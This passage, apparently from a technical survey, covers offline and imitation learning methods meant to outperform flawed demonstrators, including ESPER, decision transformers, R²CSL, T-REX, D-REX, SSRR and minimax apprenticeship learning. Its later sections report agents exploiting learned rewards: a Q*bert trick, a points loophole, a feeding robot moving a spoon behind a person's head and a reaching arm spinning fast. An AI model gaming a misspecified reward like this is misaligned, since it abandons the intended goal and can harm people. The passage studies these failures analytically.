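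Their method, ESPER, looks for outcomes that pass. A network first sorts the trajectories into groups, and its training has two objectives. Knowing a trajectory's group should help predict the demonstrator's actions, which discourages the network from putting everything in one group, but it should not help a second network predict how the environment responds. Training therefore penalizes grouping by whether the gamble won, because that would help the second network, but allows grouping by whether the demonstrator gambled.

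ESPER then estimates the average return of each group and trains an ordinary return-conditioned policy on those averages instead of the actual returns. In the opening example, every gamble is labeled 2, including the winning ones, and every safe action is labeled 6. The highest label is now 6, so asking for the highest return produces the safe action.

Most standard benchmarks involve little or no luck, so Paster and colleagues built three tasks that do. One is their gambling game. Another is Connect Four against an opponent with a 20% chance of failing to play in the rightmost column, where some of the recorded demonstrators always play. The third is a simplified version of the sliding puzzle 2048. They compared ESPER with a decision transformer, which conditions on the actual return, and with conservative Q-learning (CQL). The best possible average on each task is 1:

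| Task | Decision transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

These are the best results over all requested returns, averaged over three runs. The decision transformer's Connect Four score is uncertain because the paper's text says the model never averaged more than 0.2. On 2048, increasing the data from 250,000 to 5 million steps did not improve the model.

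ESPER may not have outperformed its best demonstrator. The 2048 data came from a random player and a trained expert, and the average returns ESPER assigned to its groups matched those two players' levels. Its 81% success rate is therefore probably about the same as the expert's. ESPER also needs a network that can predict the environment reasonably well, and its results can vary with the training settings and the grouping it finds.

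### Why long tasks are harder

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a bound on how far a policy can fall short of the requested return. For a task with H steps and at most one point per step, the bound with unlimited data is

requested return − average return obtained ≤ ε × (1/α + 2) × H².

The theorem assumes that every action in every situation has one usual result, and ε, the measure of luck, is the largest probability of any other result. The return coverage α is the share of recorded trajectories, from any given starting situation, that earned exactly the requested return. The theorem also assumes that the target return falls at each step by the reward earned.

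If ε is zero and α is above zero, the bound is zero, so the policy obtains exactly the return the user requests. The policy is therefore optimal if the user requests the best possible return. If chance affects outcomes at all, the guarantee depends heavily on coverage, because a rare return may result more from chance than from the demonstrator's choices.

Coverage tends to shrink quickly as tasks get longer. Suppose a perfect score requires the right action at every step, and the demonstrators take it 90% of the time. In a task with 10 steps, 35% of the trajectories are perfect. To guarantee an average within one point of the maximum, unusual results may occur at most once in about 490 actions. In a task with 100 steps, one trajectory in 38,000 is perfect. To guarantee an average within 10 points of the maximum (the same proportion), unusual results may occur at most once in about 38 million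 actions. The user could request a lower return that more trajectories achieved, but would then get a worse policy. These are worst cases, and many real tasks are more forgiving.

Low coverage can make a request for a high score fail even when luck plays no part. In another example by Brandfonbrener and colleagues, a demonstrator chooses one of two branches. The better branch gives 1 point per step and the worse one gives half a point, for as long as the demonstrator keeps taking the rewarding action. The demonstrator takes that action only 10% of the time on the better branch, but half of the time on the worse one. Earning 3 points takes three successes in a row on the better branch, a 0.1% chance, or six in a row on the worse branch, a 1.6% chance. A request for 3 points therefore usually selects the worse branch.

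If there are 20 steps, only a request for more than 10 points rules out the worse branch. At most one trajectory in 20 billion earns that much, so the data will almost certainly contain none. Dynamic programming, which calculates the value of a situation from the values of those that can follow it, needs only records of the individual steps. It can learn that the rewarding action on the better branch earns 1 point and can be repeated, even if nobody repeated it ten times.

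Brandfonbrener and colleagues reproduced the problem with neural networks. They recorded a point wandering over a plane, with a reward for each step in a central goal region and a penalty for each step in the ring around it. Walks that reached the goal usually spent longer in the ring than in the goal, so positive returns were very rare. The return-conditioned policies never learned to earn a positive return. When the reward increased gradually toward the goal, these policies did well, though not as well as implicit Q-learning.

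Dynamic programming also depends on coverage, because it needs records of the situations that a good policy would reach. With 25 human demonstrations of a simulated hand manipulating a pen, the decision transformer outperformed both dynamic programming methods in the comparison. Those methods did better with 5,000 expert trajectories.

### Joining parts of different trajectories

Suppose the demonstrators started from two places, S1 and S2, and some trajectories from both passed through a junction M:

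| Start | What the demonstrator did | Return |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | Stopped immediately | 0.2 |
| S1 | Went to M, then took the bad exit | 0 |
| S2 | Went to M, then took the good exit | 1 |

The learner will start from S1, where the best recorded return is 0.2. Requesting 0.2 makes it stop. Requesting 0 sends it to M and out of the bad exit, and requesting 1 is undefined because nobody earned 1 from S1.

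Dynamic programming works backward from the end. The exits from M are worth 0 and 1, so M is worth 1 to a learner that takes the better one. Going from S1 to M is therefore also worth 1, compared with 0.2 for stopping. The learner goes to M and takes the good exit, earning five times the best return any demonstrator earned from S1. This is stitching, and it uses only actions that the demonstrators had taken.

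The decision transformer has a further difficulty because its input includes earlier steps. Even if someone placed it at M and requested 1, its history would include S1, and every recorded trajectory that went from S1 to M took the bad exit. A policy that uses only the current situation and the request would take the good exit.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested both kinds of network in a simulated room with a wall. In an easy data set, the trajectories from the learner's starting point all moved upward and stopped short of the goal, but they led to places from which other trajectories continued to it. The network without history did almost as well as dynamic programming, while the decision transformer failed completely. In a harder data set, additional trajectories from the starting point went to the right, and the network without history failed too. It had succeeded earlier by copying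 the usual first move, which happened to be correct, rather than because it was asked for a high score.

Ghugare and colleagues explain stitching as a generalization problem, which also arises when the request is a goal instead of a return. At test time, the learner has to combine a situation and a goal that never occurred in the same trajectory. Supervised learning does not guarantee success on such combinations, and collecting more trajectories of the same kinds does not supply them. A larger model trained on more data may therefore still fail to stitch.

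One proposed fix is to create the missing combinations by data augmentation, pairing situations from one trajectory with goals from another. In the example, the step from S1 to M would also become training data for reaching the place beyond the good exit. With this augmentation, supervised methods completed tasks whose starting situations and goals had not appeared together in the original data.

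### Relabeling the returns

*Q-learning Decision Transformer* (Yamagata, Khalil and Santos-Rodríguez, 2022) repairs the labels instead. It estimates values with Q-learning, a form of dynamic programming, and replaces returns in the data with those estimates before training a decision transformer. The step from S1 to M would get the label 1 instead of 0, so a request for 1 at S1 would lead to M. But Q-learning can be unstable on recorded data. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes, return conditioning avoids some of the errors of learned values, which this repair reintroduces.

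*Elastic Decision Transformer* (2023) keeps the labels unchanged and varies how much history the network uses when it acts. A second network estimates the highest return that could follow from histories of different lengths, and the program uses the length with the highest estimate. At M, the history "S1, then M" has only led to 0, while M by itself has led to 1, so the program drops S1 from the history and takes the good exit. But this would not get the learner to M, because at S1 there is no earlier history to drop and the best recorded return is still 0.2.

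*How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) drops the rule that the target must fall by exactly the reward earned. At every step, its method, R²CSL, requests the best return anyone earned from the current situation onward. If the learner's path crosses that of a more successful demonstrator, it can switch to the better path. The paper proves that with unlimited data and no chance events, this does at least as well as any request that follows the usual rule. In the example, however, R²CSL still stops at S1, because it can switch only after reaching a situation that both paths share.

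A multi-step version solves this by relabeling the data backward. Each step's new label is its reward plus the larger of the return that followed in that trajectory and the best return recorded from the next situation. After one pass, the label for going from S1 to M rises from 0 to 1, and the learner then finds the whole path. Liu and colleagues prove that, when outcomes don't depend on luck, H − 1 passes are enough to find the best policy that uses only recorded actions. The method passes values backward from one situation to the previous one, much as dynamic programming does, though they present it as an extension of return conditioning.

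The R²CSL benchmark experiments use the single-step version. On nine data sets of simulated running, a plain network averaged between 54.5 and 58.2, depending on which of three fixed targets it was given, and 66.9 with R²CSL. Much of this gain may come from no longer having to guess a target. A decision transformer, whose published scores already came from chosen targets, improved only from 74.7 to 76.4.

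The maze tasks test stitching more directly. A simulated four-legged robot has to walk to a goal, and the last column adds value estimates from dynamic programming:

| Data set | Decision transformer | With R²CSL | With R²CSL and dynamic programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 59.2 | 71.4 | 97.4 |
| Small maze, diverse data | 53.0 | 62.4 | 88.2 |
| Medium maze, diverse data | 0 | 3.4 | 48.4 |

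In the medium maze, almost all of the improvement came from dynamic programming. This is strong evidence that choosing a better score to request is not enough when the learner has to join several pieces of the demonstrations.

R²CSL also doesn't account for luck. In the opening example, the best return anyone earned is 10, so the method would choose the gamble every time. Liu and colleagues describe learning in environments with luck as an open problem for this approach.

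### Is the decision transformer worth the trouble?

*When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues, 2023) compared the decision transformer with CQL and plain cloning. On the nine running data sets, CQL averaged 83.6, the decision transformer 77.5 and cloning 38.7. Moving all of the reward to the last step of each trajectory cut CQL's average to 40.8, but the decision transformer still scored 76.6. CQL now had to pass the final reward back through hundreds of steps, whereas the decision transformer gets the total reward as an input from the start.

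Bhargava and colleagues also tested robustness to luck by adding random disturbances to the actions. With good data and moderate disturbances, the performance of all three methods fell by about the same amount. With poor data and strong disturbances, CQL was the most robust. But they disturbed only the test runs, so the training data contained no additional lucky successes for the decision transformer to copy, and the experiment provides little evidence about the problem that ESPER addresses.

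Plain cloning is a weak opponent when much of the data is bad. Omori, Dong and Ross (2025), in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, repeated the comparison with filtered cloning added. They kept the top 10% of trajectories on the running tasks. For two robot-arm tasks, lifting a cube and moving a can, they kept only the successes from a set of recordings by partly trained programs. All rewards came at the end:

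| Method | Running tasks, average score | Robot arm, success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 38.7 | 45% |
| CQL | 40.8 | 30% |
| Decision transformer | 75.4 | 86% |
| Filtered cloning | 78.2 | 89% |

Filtered cloning scored higher on seven of the nine running data sets and on both robot-arm tasks, with about half as many parameters and a third of the training time. But the differences in average score are smaller than the typical variation between runs, so the results show that the simpler method is about as good rather than clearly better. Omori and colleagues explain that when all the reward comes at the end, the requested return only indicates which trajectories were good, and a filter provides the same information.

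They did not test rewards at every step, but their running-task result partly covers that case. The filter uses only each trajectory's total reward, so its score of 78.2 would not change if the reward were spread over the steps again. That score is about level with the decision transformer's 77.5 and below CQL's 83.6 in the earlier comparison.

Bhargava and colleagues found that the decision transformer did worse than plain cloning when both were trained on recordings of people controlling a robot arm in three tasks. With data from one experienced operator, cloning succeeded 91.3% of the time, the decision transformer 83.1% and CQL 45.6%. With data from six operators of mixed skill, these rates fell to 79.6%, 72.2% and 26.5%. All of these demonstrations end with the same reward, so requesting a high return cannot pick out the better ones. Bhargava and colleagues also suspect that the data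 sets were too small for the transformer.

When they mixed an equal amount of random behavior into the human data, the decision transformer became the better choice, but they did not try filtering the random behavior out. Omori and colleagues doubt the decision transformer only for robotic tasks in which the network receives positions and velocities instead of images. The best evidence for the decision transformer is still the Atari experiments in the paper that introduced it, where it beat filtered cloning on all four games.

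## Can a learner infer the goal behind flawed attempts?

If no cook turns down the heat, every recorded pancake comes out slightly scorched, and the methods described so far have no reliable way to make a better one. But some pancakes are less scorched than others, and a person comparing them could guess what the cooks were aiming for. A learner that made the same guess could try a lower heat. In reward extrapolation, the learner infers a reward function from imperfect behavior, then practices in the environment to maximize that reward, even if doing so takes it beyond anything in the records.

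### Why the usual inference stops at the demonstrator's level

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain observed behavior. The usual methods assume the demonstrator is close to optimal, so they look for a reward function under which the recorded behavior scores about as well as any behavior could.

Suppose a robot can run at a speed of 5, but its demonstrations show it running at 1, 2 and 3. If the reward grew with speed, the demonstrator would look incompetent. A reward that peaks somewhere between 1 and 3 makes the same runs look sensible, so the usual methods favor it, and a robot that optimizes it will run no faster than the demonstrator. Brown and colleagues also point out that a reward of zero everywhere makes any behavior look optimal, so the fact that a reward makes the demonstrations look optimal is weak evidence of what the demonstrator wanted.

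Some versions allow for occasional slips by assuming only that the demonstrator takes better actions more often than worse ones. But *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (Chen, Paleja and Gombolay, 2020) argues that even these versions generally can't produce a policy much better than the demonstrations.

### What a ranking adds

Now suppose someone ranks the three runs, with 3 the best and 1 the worst. The learner only has to find a reward under which the better runs score higher, which rules out the reward of zero everywhere. It no longer has to explain why the demonstrator ran at those speeds.

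Let J be a run's predicted return, the sum of the learned rewards along it. A standard model of preferences gives the probability that run j is better than run i as

P = exp(Jⱼ) / (exp(Jᵢ) + exp(Jⱼ)).

Training minimizes −ln(P), summed over the ranked pairs. Suppose the predicted return is w × speed, where w is the only number to learn. At w = 0, each of the three pairs has a probability of 50% and the total loss is 2.08. At w = 1, the probabilities are 73%, 73% and 88%, and the loss falls to 0.75. At w = −1, it rises to 4.75. Training therefore favors a positive w, so the predicted return increases with speed. When the learner practices, it will run at 5, although no demonstration went above 3.

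That is an improvement if faster really is better. But suppose the robot is carrying drinks and starts to spill them above a speed of 4, so that the true reward equals the speed up to 4 and then drops by 3 for each further unit. Running at 5 then earns 1, no more than the worst demonstration. The three ranked runs fit both cases equally well, so the learner can't tell from them where to stop speeding up.

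More rankings help if they provide new information. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* shows that, when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, each random comparison halves the range of possible weights, so seven would remove 99% of it. But comparisons between similar runs are far from random, and all three in the example give the same information about speed.

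### T-REX

Brown and colleagues turned this idea into a method called T-REX (trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation). It needs only a ranked set of demonstrations, not scores or a record of the demonstrator's actions. Twelve ranked demonstrations give 66 pairs to compare.

A neural network learns to assign a reward to each situation by minimizing the pairwise loss. Sixty-six pairs would be too few to train it, so T-REX cuts the trajectories into short snippets and labels a snippet from a better trajectory as better than one from a worse trajectory. For the simulated robots, Brown and colleagues used 5,000 pairs of 50-step snippets. Some of these labels are wrong, because a good trajectory can contain bad snippets.

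For most of the Atari games, they used 6,000 pairs of snippets and never let the snippet from the better game start earlier than the one from the worse game. This avoids comparing the slow opening of a good game with the later stages of a bad one. They also covered the score and number of lives on the screen so that the network couldn't just read them.

For the robots, T-REX trains five reward networks on different random pairs and averages their outputs, which reduces errors that the networks don't share. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm is then used to learn the task, with the learned reward in place of the true one.

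### How far did T-REX get past its demonstrations?

The three robot tasks are to move forward as fast as possible without falling. The demonstrations were snapshots of a program in training, and Brown and colleagues kept only the worst ones, in sets of different sizes. The scores are distances traveled:

| Task | Demonstrations | Best demonstration | T-REX | T-REX, ranked by time | Trained on the true reward |
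|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 9 | 12.5 | 46.9 | 51.4 | 199.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 12 | 45.0 | 61.6 | 54.9 | 199.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 24 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 154.7 | 199.1 |
| Hopper | 9 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 10.7 | 15.9 |
| Hopper | 12 | 5.4 | 10.1 | 11.4 | 15.9 |
| Hopper | 18 | 8.0 | 15.8 | 11.2 | 15.9 |
| Ant | 12 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 182.2 |
| Ant | 40 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 1.3 | 182.2 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight cases. On Hopper it came close to what a program can achieve with the true reward. With the smallest HalfCheetah set, the demonstrations show a crawl, and T-REX learned a similar but much faster crawl. Its one success on Ant, however, was negligible compared with what the robot can do.

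Brown and colleagues ranked the snapshots by their true returns, but someone who can calculate true returns doesn't need to infer a reward. To test whether T-REX works without true returns, they also ranked the snapshots by when the program produced them, assuming that it was improving. This worked about as well overall, so a learner could in principle infer a goal by watching a beginner practice. However, a program trained on the true reward produces an unusually tidy series of demonstrations, and people's attempts may differ in many ways unrelated to quality.

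Brown and colleagues also gave the robots part of their goal directly, by adding the benchmark's own penalty for large joint forces to the learned reward. The penalty alone doesn't make a robot move forward, but it may rule out some of the violent movements that a faulty reward would otherwise encourage.

The adversarial imitation method GAIL also beat the best Hopper demonstration in all three cases, with distances of 8.1, 11.0 and 12.6. Methods designed to match the demonstrator can therefore sometimes outperform it, although GAIL fell short of the best demonstration on every HalfCheetah and Ant set.

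### Atari games and human rankings

The Atari demonstrations were again 12 snapshots per game. Brown and colleagues ranked them by true score, then repeated the experiment with rankings by online workers, who watched pairs of videos and chose the better one. Six workers judged each pair, and the majority view counted:

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, workers' ranking | Pairs the workers got right |
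|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 | 63% |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 253 | 88% |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0 | 59% |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 3 | 78% |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −13 | 80% |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 | 76% |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 655 | 80% |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 | 85% |

These scores are the best of three training runs, so a typical run would score somewhat lower. Still, T-REX beat the best demonstration on seven games with true rankings and on five with the workers' rankings, which is a strong result. In a separate test on Hopper, it tolerated up to about 15% wrongly ordered pairs. The workers' rankings had a higher error rate than that in four of the five games where T-REX succeeded with them, so the tolerance varies between tasks.

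High scores don't always mean that T-REX inferred the right goal. Its learned reward for Q\*bert poorly predicted the true scores of better games. The huge score came from repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board, a trick that appears in no demonstration. In Pong, the learned reward favored long games without a clear winner. This happened to improve on demonstrators who lost badly, but it would be a poor goal for a better player.

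The demonstrators were also weak, so they were easier to beat. Brown and colleagues compare T-REX with an earlier method that learned from demonstrations 38 times better on average, plus 3,400 preference labels collected during training. That method beat its best demonstration on only three of nine games, but it outscored T-REX on four of the seven games for which both have scores, including Hero, where it reached 35,000.

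Demonstrations by human beginners gave mixed results. With 12 recordings per game, ranked by true score, T-REX beat the best person on three of five games:

| Game | Best human demonstration | T-REX |
|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,600 | 0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 1,360 | 551 |
| Q*bert | 875 | 6,869 |
| Space Invaders | 470 | 1,092 |
| Video Pinball | 4,210 | 20,000 |

The two failures, like Hero, require the player to navigate a maze while balancing several aims, such as collecting objects and avoiding enemies. A ranking of whole games gives little information about which of these aims mattered at any given moment.

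### Making the ranking with noise

*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning* introduces D-REX, which doesn't need anyone to rank the demonstrations. It clones the demonstrator, then runs the clone with a growing share of its actions replaced by random ones. D-REX ranks these runs by how little noise went into them, on the assumption that the clone is better than random behavior and that more noise makes it worse. It then proceeds as T-REX does.

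In the running example, suppose the only demonstration is at a speed of 3 and random actions don't move the robot forward. If a third of the clone's actions are random, it runs at 2, and if two thirds are random, it runs at 1. A single demonstration produces the same ranking as before, and the learner again concludes that faster is better.

D-REX beat the best demonstration on eight of nine tasks. On HalfCheetah it scored 973, compared with 188 for the best demonstration, and on Breakout 95, compared with 59. (On Q\*bert it exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points.) Except in Pong, D-REX also did better than a program that received one point for every step it survived. This suggests that it learned more than how to stay alive, which it might have learned just because random play tends to end a game early. In Pong it scored −9.5, well below the demonstrators' average of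 3.7.

Noise doesn't always make behavior worse. A little of it helped the door-unlocking program described earlier, and Pan and colleagues doubt that D-REX's assumption holds in more complex tasks. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2021), in *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration*, add that the damage depends on whether the noise comes at a critical moment, and that random slips are only some of the ways to do a task badly. They propose degrading the behavior systematically instead, and report that the resulting learned rewards match the true one at least as well as those learned using random noise.

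Even when noise does make behavior worse, the learner can draw the wrong conclusion about a habit that the demonstrators share. If the cooks always use high heat, their clone does too, and low heat appears only in the noisy runs. Those runs rank lower because of their random flips, so the learner may decide that low heat is bad. The ranking reflects how the cooks differ from random behavior, including in their shared error.

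### How much worse is a noisier run?

Chen and colleagues object that D-REX uses only the order of the noise levels. If the predicted returns of a low-noise run and a high-noise run stay fixed, the pairwise loss is lowest when the predicted return of a medium-noise run is exactly halfway between them. This is true whether the medium noise level is 50% or 1%, although a program with 1% noise should perform almost as well as one with none.

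When noise was added to trained programs on five Atari games and five simulated robot tasks, performance usually followed an S-shaped curve. On average, the fitted curve explained 99.6% of the variation, compared with 81.2% under D-REX's assumption.

Their method, self-supervised reward regression (SSRR), estimates this curve without access to the true reward. It first uses adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a relative of GAIL, to learn an initial policy and reward function. It then adds noise to the policy, scores the noisy runs with the initial reward function, and fits the S-shaped curve to those scores. Finally, it trains a new reward network so that each run's total reward matches what the curve predicts for its noise level. The initial reward function only has to show how quickly noise damages performance, so it can be useful even if it would be a poor goal to optimize.

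On HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant, SSRR's learned returns had correlations of 0.94, 0.94 and 0.97 with the true returns. For D-REX, the paper reports correlations of 0.85, 0.80 and 0.62 in one place, but −0.02 for Hopper in another. Policies trained on SSRR's rewards improved on the demonstrations by an average of 163%, 192% and 141%, compared with 49%, 89% and 39% for D-REX. Chen and colleagues also taught a real robot a topspin stroke in table tennis. The robot's shots were 32% faster than the human demonstrator's and had 40% more topspin.

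Huo, Wang and Xu (2023), in *Learning Noise-Induced Reward Functions for Surpassing Demonstrations in Imitation Learning*, keep the pairwise loss but take the size of the noise difference into account. Their method, LERP, divides the gap between two predicted returns by

√(ln η₂ − ln η₁),

where η₁ and η₂ are the lower and higher noise levels. For noise levels of 5% and 10%, this is 0.83, and for 5% and 95% it is 1.72. The network therefore needs about half as large a gap between the first two runs to be equally sure which is better.

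LERP scored highest among the compared methods on 10 of 12 tasks and beat the best demonstration on nine. On unseen pairs of runs, its reward was higher for the better run 92.7% of the time, compared with 89.9% for D-REX. On Ant, however, LERP scored 613, while a plain clone scored 697.

On Hopper, LERP's learned returns had a correlation of 0.99 with the true ones on the noisy runs, but −0.62 on runs by a program better than the demonstrator, so the learned reward tended to put those better runs in the wrong order. Yet the policy trained on it scored 2,809, compared with 973 for the clone. The learner may have improved by a different route from the better program's, but Huo and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. Their result suggests that a good policy is weak evidence that the learner has found the right reward.

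### Skilled people with clumsy controls

Some demonstrators know what to do but can't do it well through the controls they have. Even an expert has to work slowly with a joystick that moves a robot arm along one axis at a time, although the arm can move along several at once. Li, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a robot on such demonstrations in *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human*, and it finished its task in 11 seconds, ten times faster than a behavioral clone.

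Their method learns how close each situation is to the goal and ignores the demonstrator's actions. A situation from which a demonstration reached the goal in n steps gets a value of δⁿ, where δ is slightly below 1. The reward for a movement is the increase in this value. Reinforcement learning normally counts earlier rewards a little more than later ones, so a quick route to the goal is worth more than a slow one.

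An existing version of this approach gives a value of zero to situations that appear only in the robot's own attempts, which makes shortcuts look worthless. Li and colleagues instead fill in the missing values along the robot's path. Suppose δ = 0.95 and the robot leaves familiar territory 20 steps from the goal, at a value of 0.36. Four steps later, it returns to familiar territory only 8 steps from the goal, at a value of 0.66. The three situations in between then count as 17, 14 and 11 steps away, with values of 0.42, 0.49 and 0.57, so the robot earns a reward for every step of the shortcut.

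The method decides whether a situation is familiar by making several predictions for it with random parts of the network switched off. If these predictions vary no more than they do for demonstrated situations, the method uses them. It also introduces the filled-in values gradually. When Li and colleagues used them from the start on a task of picking up an object, the robot relied on bad early guesses and never learned the task.

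In a small grid world, the demonstrator could move only horizontally and vertically and needed 32 steps. The robot could also move diagonally, which allows a route of 24 steps, and it averaged 25.2 steps. None of the other methods beat the demonstrator. In a maze, the robot needed about 100 steps, compared with 264 for the demonstrator. The existing version needed 113 steps, so most of the gain came from rewarding progress and only a little from filling in the missing values.

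The real robot had to grasp and lift a cube that always started in one of three places. It trained in simulation on 550 demonstrations made with single-axis controls. In the 2025 version of the paper, the robot took 12 seconds and the clone took 100, so "ten times faster" is approximate. Li and colleagues compared the robot with a clone rather than with a person at the joystick, but the clone moved much as the person had.

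Ranking by noise would not help much here because slowing down isn't a random error. SSRR failed to learn a successful policy from this kind of data. The progress reward works because the task has a definite end to get closer to, so it wouldn't apply to a task like running as fast as possible.

### When the learned reward is wrong

A learned reward can rank almost every pair of runs correctly and still be a terrible goal. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, demonstrated this on three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target, feeding a person with a spoon and scratching an itch. They added varying amounts of noise to an expert program, ranked the runs by true reward and trained a reward network on 52,326 pairs. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one:

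| Task | New pairs ranked correctly | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front in nearly all the runs. Suppose it ends up 10, 5 or 0 centimeters in front of the mouth. Ranking these runs by distance to the mouth gives the correct order, but so does a rule that scores the spoon higher the farther back it is. If the spoon ends up 10 centimeters behind the mouth, the first rule ranks it no better than 10 centimeters in front, while the second ranks it above all the others. The network learned something close to the second rule, and the robot moved the spoon toward the back of the person's head.

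This is the same mistake as running at 5 with a tray of drinks, but it is more worrying in that the feeding data included successful runs, so the learner could have done well without going beyond them.

Tien and colleagues also ruled out the possibility that the robots had failed to optimize the learned reward. On the reaching task, the policy trained on the learned reward scored 45.0 under that reward, while the policy trained on the true reward scored only 3.4. The first policy made the robot fold its arm and spin very fast. The network had correctly ranked runs with a folded arm below successful ones, but its training data included no spinning like this, and it gave the spinning a very high score.

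Optimization makes such errors more likely to matter. A reinforcement learning algorithm searches for behavior with the highest predicted reward, so it tends to find behavior whose predicted reward is too high. This behavior is often outside the training data, where no ranking has corrected the prediction. A test on held-out pairs won't reveal the problem, because those pairs come from the same kinds of runs as the training data. Tien and colleagues found that higher accuracy on such pairs sometimes accompanied worse policies.

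Irrelevant inputs made the problem worse. The true reward for reaching depends only on the distance to the target and the size of the movement, but the network also received the angles and speeds of the joints. Removing these inputs greatly improved the policy, and the more of them remained, the worse it did. But this remedy requires already knowing which inputs matter, which is what learning a reward was meant to discover.

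*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) connects these failures to similar ones in ordinary reinforcement learning. For instance, in a video game where the coin is always on the right, an agent can learn to run right rather than to collect the coin. A learner with the wrong goal may look competent until the situation changes.

Averaging several reward networks, as T-REX does, doesn't help if they all learn the same wrong rule from runs that approach the mouth from the front.

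Tien and colleagues recommend more varied data, and further rankings while the policy is learning. Once someone sees a run where the spoon is behind the person's head and ranks it last, the wrong rule no longer fits the rankings. Pan and colleagues criticize T-REX and D-REX for optimizing a reward that stays fixed while the learner reaches unfamiliar situations. Updating the reward requires someone to keep judging new behavior, which T-REX was designed to avoid, and to do so before the robot does any harm.

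## Can beating the demonstrator be guaranteed?

Methods like T-REX often beat their demonstrators, but they don't rule out failures such as a robot moving the spoon to the back of someone's head. The guarantees for advantage weighting and return conditioning don't apply, because both methods need records that include rewards. A guarantee is still possible without rewards if the learner has other information about the goal.

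### Knowing which direction is better

*A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of features that the learner can measure, such as speed and safety. The weights are zero or more and sum to 1, so the learner knows that more of a feature never lowers the reward, but it doesn't know how much each feature matters.

An earlier algorithm by Abbeel and Ng trains a learner to match the demonstrator's average on every feature. The learner therefore earns about the same return as the demonstrator, whatever weight the reward gives each feature, even if the demonstrator performs badly.

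Syed and Schapire instead set up a game. The learner chooses a policy π, and an imaginary opponent then chooses the weights w that make it look worst compared with the expert. If μ(π) lists the policy's average total for each feature and μ_E lists the expert's, the learner looks for the policy that achieves

v = max over π of (min over w of w · (μ(π) − μ_E)).

The result, v, is the margin by which the learner is sure to beat the expert.

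Suppose the expert scores 3 on speed and 5 on safety, with weights w and 1 − w. A policy that scores 4 on speed and 6 on safety leads the expert by w × 1 + (1 − w) × 1 = 1, whatever w is. A policy that scores 5 on both leads by 2w, which is 2 if only speed matters and 0 if only safety does. The learner prefers the first policy because it is certain to beat the expert, while the second might only tie. But the second would score higher than the first if speed had more than half of the weight.

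The learner may also choose among policies at random. Suppose a third policy scores (2, 9), which would lose to the expert if only speed mattered. Using it on two trips out of seven and the (5, 5) policy on the other five gives average scores of about 4.14 and 6.14. This mixture is sure to beat the expert by at least 1.14 on average, a larger guaranteed margin than any of the three policies achieves alone.

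The margin v is never negative, so at worst the learner ties with the expert. If the opponent had to announce the weights first, the learner could respond with the best policy for those weights, which by definition earns at least as much as the expert. In the actual game the learner moves first, but by von Neumann's minimax theorem, the order doesn't change the result when the learner can mix policies at random.

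To find the mixture, the algorithm starts with equal weights and computes the best policy for them. It then shifts weight toward the features where that policy compares worst with the expert, and repeats. The final learner picks one of the resulting policies at random at the start of each run. The algorithm uses the demonstrations only to estimate the expert's averages, but the worst-case guarantee requires many demonstrations. With three features, returns between −10 and 10, and rewards that lose 10% of their value with each step of delay, getting within one point of v with 95% confidence takes about 8,600 recorded drives, even if the algorithm makes no other errors.

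Syed and Schapire tested the method in a simulated car on a three-lane highway, with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road:

| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Learner, given the fast expert | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Learner, given the bad expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |
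| Learner with no expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The bad expert tried to hit other cars and leave the road. The learner did far better, but its results were the same as those of a learner that had no expert and maximized its worst-case return. So the improvement came from the researchers' knowledge that crashes are bad and speed is good, which they had built into the features.

Without that knowledge, the guaranteed improvement disappears. If nobody knows whether speed is good or bad, the list of features has to include both speed and its negative. The (4, 6) policy is ahead by 1 on speed but behind by 1 on negative speed, and the opponent can put all the weight on negative speed. Syed and Schapire note that including the negative of every feature forces v to zero, so the learner goes back to mimicking the expert.

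### How accurate must a learned reward be?

*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, which introduced D-REX, gives a condition for learners that infer the reward. Suppose the learned reward differs from the true one by at most e in any situation. If a reward t steps away counts γᵗ as much as an immediate one, the weights of all steps sum to 1/(1 − γ). A policy's return under the learned reward therefore differs from its true return by at most e/(1 − γ).

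Let J be the true return and Ĵ the return under the learned reward. If π\* is the best policy under the true reward and π̂ the best under the learned one, then

J(π\*) ≤ Ĵ(π\*) + e/(1 − γ) ≤ Ĵ(π̂) + e/(1 − γ) ≤ J(π̂) + 2e/(1 − γ).

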